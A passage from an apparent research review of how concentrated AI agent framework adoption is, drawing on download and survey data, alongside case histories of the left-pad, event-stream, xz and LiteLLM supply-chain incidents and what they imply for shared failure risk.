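In total, 88% would have allowed the malicious releases. Only 9% named an exact version, compared with 35.0% of the specifications in agent frameworks. Part of the difference may arise because some of the files that Huang and colleagues read can hold settings that apply to a framework's developers but not to people who install it. LiteLLM also releases new versions so often that naming an exact version quickly becomes a nuisance, and doing so delays fixes.

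### How concentrated is adoption?

The measurements so far count packages, not how many people use each one, so Huang and colleagues collected download figures for April 2026. They report that the five most downloaded frameworks (LangChain, Anthropic's SDK, LangGraph, OpenAI's agent framework and Pydantic AI) account for over 93% of all downloads. But the figures in their table put the share at 91.5%, or 429.4 million of 469.1 million downloads a month.

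A more serious problem is that the list includes the software development kit (SDK) of Anthropic, a model provider. Huang and colleagues describe it as infrastructure that other packages depend on. Many of its 103.8 million downloads may therefore come from people who only want to call Anthropic's models, or who use another framework that needs it. Without the SDK, the total is 365.3 million and LangChain's share rises from 50% to 64%. LlamaIndex moves into the top five, which then account for 92% of downloads. The correction barely affects the claim that five frameworks dominate downloads, but it makes LangChain's lead much larger.

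LangChain and LangGraph also come from the same company, and together they have 76%. They are not independent alternatives, because installing LangGraph also downloads langchain-core, and the current version of LangChain requires LangGraph. If most of LangChain's 233.1 million downloads were of the current version, LangGraph should have had about as many, but it had 44.9 million. Either most LangChain downloads were of older versions, or the two figures count installations differently.

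Huang and colleagues collected two other measures of use from GitHub, where many developers publish their code. One is the number of public projects that GitHub lists as depending on a framework. The other is the number of search results for the framework in the files where projects declare their requirements. Leaving out Anthropic's SDK, the shares are:

| Measure | LangChain | LangChain and LangGraph | Top five |
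|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| Dependent projects on GitHub | 74% | 84% | 96% |
| Search results in requirement files | 28% | 42% | 69% |

The second row overstates the concentration because GitHub had no figures for several newer frameworks, including OpenAI's and Google's. LangChain still ranks first in the third row, but its share there is less than half its share of downloads. Repeated installs by automated systems could explain part of the gap, as could a preference for LangChain in private code.

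Models of correlated failure give different results depending on whether framework shares are measured by downloads or by search results. Weighted by downloads, two randomly chosen agents have about a 43% chance of using the same framework, the same as if there were 2.3 frameworks of equal size. Weighted by search results, the chance is about 14%, equivalent to roughly seven equal frameworks. If each framework has an independent 2% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures among 1,000 agents would be about 92 using download shares and 52 using search shares, compared with 140 for a single framework and 44 for ten equal ones. Present data therefore do not show whether the market is closer to one framework or to ten. Both estimates also ignore shared packages such as pydantic, which make the true correlation higher.

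GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are a poor substitute for any of these measures. MetaGPT had the second-highest number of stars but only 42,000 downloads a month.

### Why concentration may persist

Developers increasingly have language models write their code, which may favour frameworks that are already popular. Huang and colleagues tested how well two coding models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could build agents with each framework. Each model wrote one agent per framework for each of four benchmarks, for a total of 408 agents. In one version of the experiment, the models had no documentation or source code and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

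Even so, 136 of the 408 agents (33%) ran properly and made real use of the framework. The successes tended to involve more popular frameworks, with a median download rank of 22nd, compared with 34th for the failures. Huang and colleagues attribute this to popular frameworks having more code in the training data. A developer who asks a model to write an agent may find that LangChain works at the first attempt and a newer framework does not. If the developer then chooses LangChain and publishes the result, this adds to the code the next model is trained on.

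The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers assigned the frameworks, so they did not test which ones the models would choose. Popular frameworks may also be easier to use for other reasons, such as better design. *ImportSnare* (2025) provides some evidence about choice, reporting that models strongly favour a few libraries when the request does not point them to others.

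The success rate rose to 40% when the models could read a framework's source code but not its documentation, which suggests that new frameworks can overcome the disadvantage. With documentation alone it was only 28%, apparently because the models copied short introductory examples without adapting them. A model that reads the source code first relies less on its memory, so the advantage of popular frameworks could shrink as coding agents do this routinely.

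### From packages to applications

Two studies from 2025 extend the measurements to other software built on language models. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of 13,486 related packages on PyPI and npm. The five best-connected packages had an average of 1,207 dependents each, or about 9% of the graph, while a quarter of the packages had no links. The graph probably understates the concentration because the researchers removed general-purpose tools. Pydantic and requests, the packages with the most dependents in the data on agent frameworks, belong to that category.

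Ma and colleagues studied 3,859 Hugging Face applications, which are closer to what people actually run. Nearly half of the dependency chains (46.6%) were seven levels deep, and the deepest had 15. The average depth for PyPI packages in 2018 was below two, although the two studies measured depth slightly differently. Developers who check only the packages they chose therefore miss most of the chain. Ma and colleagues also found that 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability.

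### What graphs and downloads leave out

Package reach counts only packages, so it misses most deployed agents. In the six-package registry, framework B has a reach of zero because no other package needs it, but thousands of companies could be running agents built on it. Conversely, a retry library might have a large reach only because many abandoned projects once listed it as a dependency.

Download counts do not fill this gap, because a company that rebuilds its agent every night can add 30 downloads a month for one deployment, while another downloads a framework once and copies it to 1,000 machines. Published version ranges can also mislead, because an application can pin exact versions of dependencies even when the packages it uses allow a range. FutureSearch's count of 2,337 packages could not include such pins. For example, LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the malicious releases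 did not affect customers who ran the official ready-made image of its gateway server, in which the dependencies were pinned.

A graph also treats every dependency alike, whether a program uses all of a package or a single function. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than 70% of the code in an average Python project's dependencies never ran. An accidental flaw in that unused code may be harmless, but malicious code in a release can run as soon as someone installs the package.

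Finally, the figures from GitHub cover only public projects, and companies usually keep the code of their customer-service agents or internal assistants private. Companies may use the popular frameworks more often or less often than hobbyists do. Some teams avoid frameworks altogether and write their own loop around a model provider's package, so they do not appear in any framework's figures. Researchers have to ask the people who build the agents to find out how common this is.

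## Surveys and interviews on how deployed agents are built

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked the builders of agents in two ways. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents already had real users, 14 of them in full production and six in pilots. They also collected 306 responses to an online survey, 86 of which concerned agents in production or a pilot. The two methods gave nearly opposite results:

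| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Own code, no outside framework | 85% (17 of 20) | 39% |
| Outside framework | 15% (3 of 20) | 61% |
| of which LangChain or LangGraph | 10% (2 of 20) | 25% |
| of which others | DSPy 5% | CrewAI 11%, LlamaIndex 4%, Swarm 4%, unlisted 18% |

DSPy is a package that can tune prompts automatically, CrewAI organises several agents into a team, and Swarm is a lightweight framework from OpenAI.

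The survey percentages come from far fewer than 86 people, because the question about frameworks was in an optional second part that most respondents skipped. The published figures match 17 out of 28 answers, which gives the 61% a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 76%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, since a difference this large would occur less than once in 300 tries if both were random samples of the same population.

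### Why the two results differ

For the interviews, the researchers started with large technology companies in their professional network, then searched more widely. Fifteen of the 20 teams came from late-stage or mature organisations, and 15 of the agents served users at other companies. These teams are likely to have engineers who can write an agent loop themselves, and the agent is often part of what they sell. The researchers advertised the survey at a conference in Berkeley, at a meetup, in an online course on agents and on social media. People who have recently taken such a course probably rely on frameworks more than engineers at a large technology company do. About half of the surveyed agents served their own organisation's employees.

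Another explanation, from Pan and colleagues, is that teams move to their own code as their agents mature. Two of the interviewed teams built prototypes with frameworks such as CrewAI, then replaced the frameworks with their own code for production to reduce the burden of dependencies. But the survey also covered prototypes, research projects and retired systems, and the share using a framework was almost the same across all 43 answers as among deployed agents alone. If teams regularly dropped frameworks on the way to production, the share should be higher among prototypes. This test is weak because only about 15 of the 43 answers concerned agents that were not deployed, but its result does not support the maturity explanation.

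The survey and interviews also worded the question differently. The survey asked whether respondents were using an openly available "agent-focused programming framework" to implement the system, and the "no" option was for people who used only in-house code or standard programming tools. If the online shop wrote its own agent loop but used LangChain to prepare its product manuals for searching, its developers should answer "yes". In the interviews, the researchers asked open questions about the programming framework and the architecture, so they could easily count the same shop as a team with custom code. The 25% for LangChain and LangGraph comes from a follow-up survey question about which single framework supported most of the system, so some of the other respondents may use LangChain for a smaller part.

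Sampling and wording therefore probably explain more of the gap than maturity does. Neither figure is a good estimate for deployed agents in general, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The estimated risk of simultaneous failure depends heavily on which of the two figures is used. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, each framework had a 2% chance of failing in a year. If agents with custom code fail at the same rate but independently of each other, the standard deviation is about 40 failures a year with the survey's shares and about 16 with the interviews' shares, compared with 92 with download shares. All of these figures depend on the assumption that custom agents have nothing important in common.

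### Estimates from vendors and communities

Several vendors have also published figures. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, based its *State of AI Engineering* on data from customers' systems instead of a questionnaire. It checked the dependencies of the services it monitors for about 35 frameworks, and found at least one at just over 9% of organisations in early 2025 and almost 18% at the beginning of 2026. Growth was similar at start-ups and large enterprises.

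This method does not depend on what people remember or how they understand the word "framework". However, many of Datadog's customers may run software that calls a model without being an agent, so the share among organisations that build agents is probably higher than 18%. These customers also use cloud services more than companies in general. The growth is more informative than the level, because it is hard to reconcile with a general move away from frameworks.

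For *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), Temporal, a vendor of orchestration software, surveyed 554 people in the United States, Britain and the surrounding region in April and May 2026. Temporal published separate results for teams that considered themselves successful and for the rest. Together, these results imply that about 48% of respondents build on OpenAI's agent framework. This is very different from the survey by Pan and colleagues, in which only one respondent named an OpenAI framework, and from the download figures, in which LangChain leads.

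OpenAI's framework may have grown quickly, but the respondents may also have differed. Temporal recruited people who *use* agents, most often to write code, and some may have selected a company because they use its products. Only about 6% selected LangChain or LangGraph, but the question covered AI tools in general, so the figure does not measure LangChain's share among frameworks.

LangChain was more widely used in DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a 2025–2026 community survey on AI applications of all kinds. Among respondents, who could give more than one answer, 56% used LangChain, 34% used no framework and 19% had built their own. The organisers give no sample size, and the percentages could have come from as few as 32 respondents.

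LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by the framework's vendor, had 1,340 responses in late 2025 but gives no share for any framework. Its respondents mentioned LangChain and LangGraph in written answers about the agents they use, as expected in a survey LangChain ran. *LangGraph Voted Market and Innovation Leader For Agent Orchestration Platforms* (Berry, 2026) reports that 25.2% of 226 developers named LangGraph the market leader. This measures reputation, since the developers were voting on brands and not describing their own systems.

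### Why teams write their own code

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave three main reasons. The first was flexibility, because production agents have to work with a company's own infrastructure and data. One company installs its agents in many different client environments and needed its own orchestration code to do so.

They also said that an agent loop is simple to write. One team wrote its own version of ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a sequence of tasks that their developers set in advance, so they have less use for a framework's elaborate planning features. A large framework can add many packages to such an agent but little useful code.

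The remaining reason was security and privacy. Some companies prohibit certain external libraries, which forces their teams to write a replacement.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends frameworks for prototypes and for connecting quickly to many tools. It recommends custom code where cost or speed is critical, where developers need close control over the model's input, or where the code around the model distinguishes the product.

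Pan and colleagues do not report how many teams gave each reason, and teams that are content with a framework might describe the tradeoff differently. The reported reasons do not include the risk of failing at the same time as everyone else, but the teams that gave them add diversity as a side effect of wanting control and fewer dependencies.

### Version conflicts and maintenance

Complaints from users help explain why a team might stop using a framework. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,575 public agent projects from GitHub and 8,710 discussions among their developers, up to July 2025. GPT-4 summarised the discussions, and the researchers sorted the problems by type and checked 500 summaries by hand.

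One of the paper's main findings is that 23.53% of technical obstacles were directly related to version dependencies. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure is "over 25%" of obstacles, or over 23% of *projects*, which is a different quantity. It seems safe to say only that about a quarter of the reported problems involved versions.

When pydantic, a widely shared package, moved from version 1 to version 2, many LangChain builds failed. LangChain's core package and LangGraph have had conflicting version requirements even though the same company makes both. CrewAI pinned LiteLLM and pydantic so strictly that developers often could not use CrewAI with other frameworks. AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, changed its design incompatibly between versions 0.2 and 0.4. Its community split, and several competing packages appeared on PyPI.

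Wang and colleagues conclude that AutoGen and LangChain are the hardest of ten frameworks to maintain. They also report that over 78% of developers said these two made prototypes quick to build, while about 42% said LangChain's many layers slowed them down on complex or unusual tasks. One developer had to go through seven layers of code to make a single change. These findings are consistent with what the two interviewed teams did when they used a framework for the prototype and their own code for production.

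People mostly start a discussion when something has gone wrong, and popular frameworks attract more discussions. About half of the 11,910 discussions the researchers used to compare frameworks were about LangChain. The study can therefore show what kinds of problems developers have, but not how often agents built on LangChain break compared with agents built on other frameworks. It also excludes private code.

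Wang and colleagues also reported that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combined at least two frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. A quarter of the 1,575 projects is about 394, and if 96% of those used two frameworks each, there would be more than 750 uses. Their table lists only 199 for all ten frameworks across the whole collection. The 96% probably describes a smaller group of projects that had already named several frameworks, or is based on a broader definition of a framework.

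Some developers combine frameworks, which exposes their agents to failures in each one. For example, some use LangChain to connect AutoGen to language models, so their agents stop if either framework fails. Surveys that record only one main framework don't capture these combinations.

### Does custom code remove the shared risk?

An agent with its own loop is not affected by a flaw in LangChain's loop, a change to LangChain's defaults or a malicious release of LangChain, but it can still depend on the same packages as other agents. Pan and colleagues say that the 17 custom systems call the models' interfaces directly, but don't say which packages make the calls. In the survey, someone whose code uses OpenAI's package, pydantic and LiteLLM could truthfully answer that they use no agent framework.

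*Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In about 4 million lines, the study found no agent framework in any production code, although its authors had expected some. Gemini CLI does not even use Google's own frameworks.

Yet the part of each agent that tracks its tools relies on a small set of components for checking data: pydantic for Python; Zod, TypeBox and Effect Schema for JavaScript and TypeScript; and a built-in feature of Rust. A fault in pydantic could therefore affect custom agents and most Python frameworks at the same time. The agents written in Rust avoid this dependency, and those in TypeScript are spread over several packages, so custom code reduces the overlap somewhat. Coding agents are also an unusual sample, because their makers compete on this kind of code.

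One of the eleven, OpenCode, uses a package from Vercel to communicate with models and tools. *Harness Engineering* does not count this package as an agent framework, but Datadog does. OpenCode would therefore be a custom agent in one study and a framework user in the other, though it is equally exposed to a bad release from Vercel under either classification.

Different agents can also depend on the same model provider's package. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, and ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. More than two thirds of organisations in LangChain's survey used OpenAI's models. The provider's own package is often the most convenient way to call these models, and many frameworks also depend on it. Teams can send ordinary web requests instead, but none of the surveys asked whether they do.

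Gateways may matter more than frameworks, since they often hold the keys to several providers. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models, and Datadog recommends sending requests through a gateway. A team that uses several models therefore has a reason to install a gateway library such as LiteLLM, even if it has dropped its framework. It could instead write its own gateway or pay for a hosted one, and the surveys do not show how many teams choose each option.

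Agents that share no packages may still fail on the same tasks if they use the same language model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 500 programming tasks. Two agents with the same model but different frameworks both succeeded or both failed on 85–93% of tasks, compared with 47–88% for agents with the same framework but different models. Two unrelated agents that each solve three quarters of the tasks would agree on 62.5% by chance. These failures are unsolved tasks, not outages or break-ins, but they show that replacing the framework leaves the model in place as an important common cause of failure.

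The standard deviation of 16 calculated from the interview shares is therefore too low if custom agents share packages. In the earlier example, it was 98 when every organisation wrote its own framework but used a common library. If only half of them used the library, it would still be about 49. Researchers would need lists of the packages installed in deployed agents to find out which case is closer to reality. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of such systems.

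## Three incidents before agent frameworks: left-pad, event-stream and xz

Dependency counts and surveys can only indicate how far a fault might spread, so researchers rely on incident reports to learn what happened when a widely used package failed. Three of the best-documented incidents involved left-pad, event-stream and xz, packages that individuals maintained and that had nothing to do with AI.

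### Left-pad

Left-pad was an 11-line JavaScript package that added characters to the start of a text until it reached a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had also published a package called kik. The messaging company Kik wanted that name, and when the two could not agree, it appealed to npm, the company that ran the npm registry, which decided in Kik's favour. Under npm's usual procedure, the transfer would have broken nothing, because the old versions would have stayed in the registry and Kik would have used a new version number. But Koçulu withdrew kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning.

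npm described the consequences in a report later that week. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March 2016, it began to see hundreds of failures a minute, as projects that needed left-pad, directly or through other packages, tried to download it. Within ten minutes, a developer named Cameron Westland had published a replacement that worked the same way. Npm allowed anyone to take over an abandoned name, provided they used new version numbers. Westland's version was 1.0.0, and the failures continued, because the popular programming tools Babel and Atom relied on a package that asked for exactly version 0.0.3. Npm restored 0.0.3 from a backup by 4:55 p.m., about two and a half hours after the trouble began. According to JavaScript Weekly, the withdrawal had disrupted Kik's own builds too.

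Exact version pinning had prolonged the outage, which could also have turned into an attack. Westland meant well, but an attacker could have taken the name just as quickly and published harmful code under it. Volunteers claimed the other 272 names about as quickly, sometimes with dummy packages meant only to keep attackers out.

The following week, npm restricted the removal of packages. Publishers could still remove a version freely in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's support staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other installations. If every version of a package was removed, npm would put a placeholder under its name. Some users reacted by publishing packages that depended on everything in the registry, so that every package had at least one dependent. In *on dependency squatter packages* (npm, 2016), the company announced that it was removing these packages.

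Withdrawals became the most common subject of support requests, and npm (2020) relaxed the rules. Publishers can now withdraw a new package within 72 hours if nothing else in the public registry depends on it. After 72 hours, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The download limit matters for agents because npm counts downloads by a company's private agent, even though it doesn't count the agent as a dependent.

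These rules restrict publishers, but the registry can also make mistakes. On 6 January 2018, npm wrongly removed a user and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, which disrupted many installations, according to npm's *Incident report* (2018). The rules also do not apply to PyPI, which supplies most of the packages in the shop's agent.

### Event-stream

Event-stream helps JavaScript programs process data that arrives in pieces. Dominic Tarr wrote it in 2011 and soon moved on to better designs of his own. It became popular only later, when the build tool Gulp used it, he explained in a 2018 Changelog interview, *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*. By then he had 422 packages on npm and had made no feature changes to event-stream for five years. Its users still sent him requests, and he found turning them down a burden.

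Around the start of September 2018, a stranger emailed Tarr and offered to spend a few hours a week on the package. Nobody had offered to help before, and Tarr gave the stranger the right to publish new releases. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), he wrote that sharing such rights had long been common in the npm community and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

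Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) describes what happened next. The new maintainer began with harmless improvements. On 9 September, a release of event-stream added a dependency on a small package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. That release accepted newer versions of flatmap-stream, so when a malicious version appeared on 5 October, anyone who then installed event-stream could receive the malicious code, even though event-stream had not changed.

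The code did nothing on most computers. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it targeted only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet from the payment company BitPay, and was designed to steal from accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

The attack went undetected for 46 days. On 29 October, a developer reported an unexplained warning in nodemon, a programming tool that used event-stream. The warning appeared because the attacker had used an outdated function. On 20 November, Ayrton Sparling suspected an attack and opened issue 116, "I don't know what to say", on event-stream's GitHub page. According to Changelog, he asked why a stranger had access to the project.

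Tarr could no longer remove the bad release because he had given up access to hundreds of his old packages a few weeks after the handover. He included event-stream because someone else seemed to be looking after it. npm said its security team learned of the problem on the morning of 26 November, six days after Sparling's post, and then removed the malicious code from the registry. The exposure had lasted 52 days.

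BitPay first said that no public version of Copay contained the code, then confirmed that several did. It is unclear whether anyone lost money. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) states that the attack directly affected several users but gives no evidence for this. Tarr said in the interview that the attack had failed completely. Cyware quotes BitPay as saying it was still investigating whether anyone had used the code against its customers.

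BitPay then locked its dependencies. Apart from security patches, it now updates them only with a major release of the wallet, and more than a month usually passes between the first test version and the public one. A delay of exactly one month would have been too short here, because it would have ended on 5 November, 15 days before Sparling's post. Arvanitis and colleagues also doubt that pinning would have stopped the attack, since Copay's developers could have updated to the malicious version by hand.

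### Xz

Xz is a compression library that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, largely alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to trace how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his work:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| April–June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin to work faster or hand over the project |
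| December 2022 | Tan adds code to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a first release |
| January 2024 | Tan gains control of the project's web page |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, with a backdoor |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund alerts Debian and other Linux distributors |

The accounts that complained in 2022 were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online. Collin replied on 8 June that his health limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Three weeks later, he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

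Tan also did a lot of useful work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches from Tan across several projects. Przymus and Durieux report in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) that only eight changes to xz were malicious. If those eight were among 500 patches, a reviewer of a random tenth of the patches would have had a 57% chance of seeing at least one malicious change (1 − 0.9⁸), and would still have had to recognise it as harmful. Most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny.

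Checking signatures would not have helped either, because Tan was by then a legitimate maintainer whose signatures were genuine. Collin confirms in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that Tan created and signed both bad releases.

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time on a test version of Debian. Ssh is the standard way to log in to a remote server. In his message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then found that the project's own releases contained a backdoor, which apparently let outsiders get into a server without permission.

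Few stable systems had the backdoor, because Linux distributions usually try out new versions in development branches first. Debian had put 5.6.0 into its "unstable" and "testing" branches, and Vumetric's *XZ Utils backdoor update* lists two pre-release versions of Fedora as affected but no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Python's developers checked their releases and found none included a backdoored version, according to *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* (2024).

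The attacker had tried to shorten this delay. Tan wrote to a Fedora developer three days after publishing 5.6.0. On 25 March another suspicious account asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian did so two days later. Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm. Meanwhile, a developer had changed systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux systems, to reduce its dependencies. This change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

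Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor, but there was a lot to clean up. Debian shut down its build machines to reinstall them, and Collin had to review years of Tan's work before he released a clean version in May. *XZ Utils backdoor* notes that in August 2025 researchers still found the backdoor in several ready-made Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. Debian's developers declined to remove the images, describing them as historical artefacts.

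### Potential reach and actual harm

| | Left-pad | Event-stream | Xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | the author withdrew the package | a stranger received publishing rights | a contributor earned trust over two years |
| Potential reach | many thousands of projects | thousands of packages, millions of downloads | nearly 30,000 Linux packages |
| Known harm | failed builds for 2.5 hours | malicious code in one wallet, thefts unconfirmed | no known break-ins |
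| Time to discovery | minutes | 46 days | 33 days |
| First sign | failed builds | an unexpected warning | slow logins |

The figure for xz comes from *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) and counts the Debian and Ubuntu packages that used the library, most of which never received a bad version. For event-stream, Snyk reported 3,931 dependent packages and 8 million downloads. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimates 12 million downloads, apparently from 1.5 million a week for eight weeks, which would include downloads of safe versions. Neither download count is a good measure of harm, because the malicious code targeted a single product.

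The last factor in the earlier formula for affected deployments is the share in which a bad release takes effect. The event-stream attacker deliberately kept this share tiny, but someone with the same access could have written code that stole passwords from every computer it reached. For xz, few machines had installed a bad release when Freund made his discovery, but their number would have grown as the new version moved into stable systems. The small amount of known harm is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are usually limited.

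The event-stream and xz attacks were both discovered by accident. Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating a half-second delay in logins, and the nodemon warning that exposed the event-stream attack appeared only because the attacker had used an outdated function. Arvanitis and colleagues think conventional program analysis would probably have missed the event-stream code because it became active in so few places. Tan had already responded to one set of suspicious errors in xz by publishing version 5.6.1, and a more careful backdoor might not have slowed logins.

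Wayne, in *stamping on eventstream*, warns against looking for a single root cause. The attack depended on Tarr, a tired maintainer, sharing his publishing rights, but it would also have failed if Copay had kept an older version, and it would have done less damage if someone had followed up the first warning in October.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports do not show how often people attempt such attacks, because they do not show what share of attacks is discovered. Two known attacks suggest about 4 attempts if half are discovered and about 20 if only a tenth are. The reports also omit attempts that fail early, since a maintainer who turns down a helpful stranger will probably never learn whether the stranger was an attacker.

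The times to discovery have a similar bias. An attack that is still hidden has no discovery date, so it cannot raise the average. The figures of 46 and 33 days come from attacks that someone noticed fairly quickly, so the typical attack may stay hidden longer.

The number of known attacks depends on the definition. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes xz as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, a description that excludes the event-stream attack more than five years earlier. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that they studied a single case. In hindsight, they found warning signs such as rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but they say that enthusiastic and honest contributors often show the same signs.

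### Do the cases carry over to company-backed frameworks?

Hafner and colleagues called npm's dependence on a few packages "probably not alarming", because companies and large professional communities often support the most important ones, but they did not test this. Individuals maintained left-pad, event-stream and xz, which fits the idea, but confirming it would require a comparison with company-backed packages. Xz also shows that an important package can have hardly any support.

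Companies back LangChain and LiteLLM, which makes a takeover like Tan's less likely. Paid developers have a reason to keep answering users even when the work is no fun, and an employer can replace them with someone whose identity it has checked. An attacker would have to get hired or persuade an employee to approve a harmful change. Przymus and Durieux expect patient attacks like Tan's to be hard to detect in commercial settings too, but their evidence comes from a volunteer project. A company could also stop investing in a framework that many people still use, which could leave it in the same position as event-stream.

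The smaller packages that a framework depends on are a greater concern, because the company behind the framework can vet only its own staff, and some of these packages have only one or two maintainers. BitPay employed its own developers but still shipped malicious code from a package that a stranger controlled.

A delay before new releases reached most Linux users protected them from the xz backdoor, but PyPI has no such delay. Event-stream was available directly from npm and, more slowly, from Red Hat and Fedora. Red Hat and Fedora never published the malicious version, according to Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)*, but people who installed the package directly from npm did not have that protection. A backdoor that stayed hidden for 33 days in a frequently updated PyPI package such as LiteLLM could reach many agents that don't pin its version.

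A company has little to gain from withdrawing its own popular framework, so a dispute like the one that led to left-pad's removal seems less likely. The framework could still become unavailable if the registry made a mistake, as npm did in 2018, or if the author of a small dependency withdrew that package.

Earning a maintainer's trust may also take less effort now. Tan spent more than two years on xz, but much of that time went into documentation, translations and small fixes that automated tools can suggest. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the effort further. One attacker could then try to win the trust of many small libraries' maintainers at once, including those of libraries that agent frameworks depend on. An attacker can also avoid this work by stealing an employee's publishing credentials.

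## Malicious releases of LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework

Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and of Microsoft Agent Framework in November. All three added code that stole credentials. Both LiteLLM attacks started with a stolen or leaked credential and took about a month at most, compared with the two years Jia Tan spent earning trust in the xz project. Nobody has confirmed how the attackers got access to Microsoft's package.

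### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for security problems. According to Akamai (2026), on 19 March a group called TeamPCP altered 76 of the 77 published versions of a component that runs Trivy in automated pipelines, using an access token it had stolen from the Trivy project about three weeks earlier. These pipelines test, package and publish software, so they often hold valuable keys. Any organisation whose pipeline ran the altered component could have had its keys stolen.

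Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign had already passed through npm and two security firms, Aqua Security and Checkmarx, when it reached PyPI on 24 March. The attackers used credentials stolen at each stage to carry out the next.

LiteLLM's pipeline used a scanner called Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why this led to a malicious release. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy's version, so the pipeline picked up a compromised one. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only other steps needed. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. An official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

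LiteLLM doesn't need Trivy to run, so Trivy is not among its dependencies. The dependency graphs that researchers use to measure package reach would not have shown the route from Trivy to LiteLLM, even though a fault in Trivy affected everyone who installed the newest LiteLLM.

The attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Six minutes later, the second release reached an engineer's laptop at the company FutureSearch. The engineer's project accepted only older versions of LiteLLM, but that limit did not protect the laptop, because the code editor automatically started a separate tool that depended on LiteLLM and did not exclude the new release.

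According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a bug in the malicious code then overloaded the laptop with about 11,000 processes, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first mistook the processes for a harmless tool stuck in a loop. By 11:40 they had found the malicious code. At 11:58 the engineer confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it and alerted PyPI's security team, and four minutes later FutureSearch published a warning.

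As with event-stream and xz, a person found this attack by accident because the attackers had made a mistake. Automated scanners had detected the releases earlier, but this did not get them removed straight away. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's tools detected and blocked the releases within seconds. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) shows that a public scanning project flagged version 1.82.8 at 11:15, 43 minutes before the engineer wrote to PyPI.

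The attackers may also have tried to keep users from learning about the attack. Automated accounts flooded the discussion of it on LiteLLM's GitHub page. FutureSearch cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy in which 76% of these accounts overlapped with a network that had earlier disrupted discussions about Trivy.

### How long people could install the releases

Published estimates of the exposure window range from about 40 minutes to 5.5 hours. The most reliable is 2 hours and 32 minutes, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), since PyPI imposed the quarantine that stopped further installations. The upload was at 10:39, so the quarantine began at about 13:11. PyPI also states that the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, the same time FutureSearch's engineer raised the alarm.

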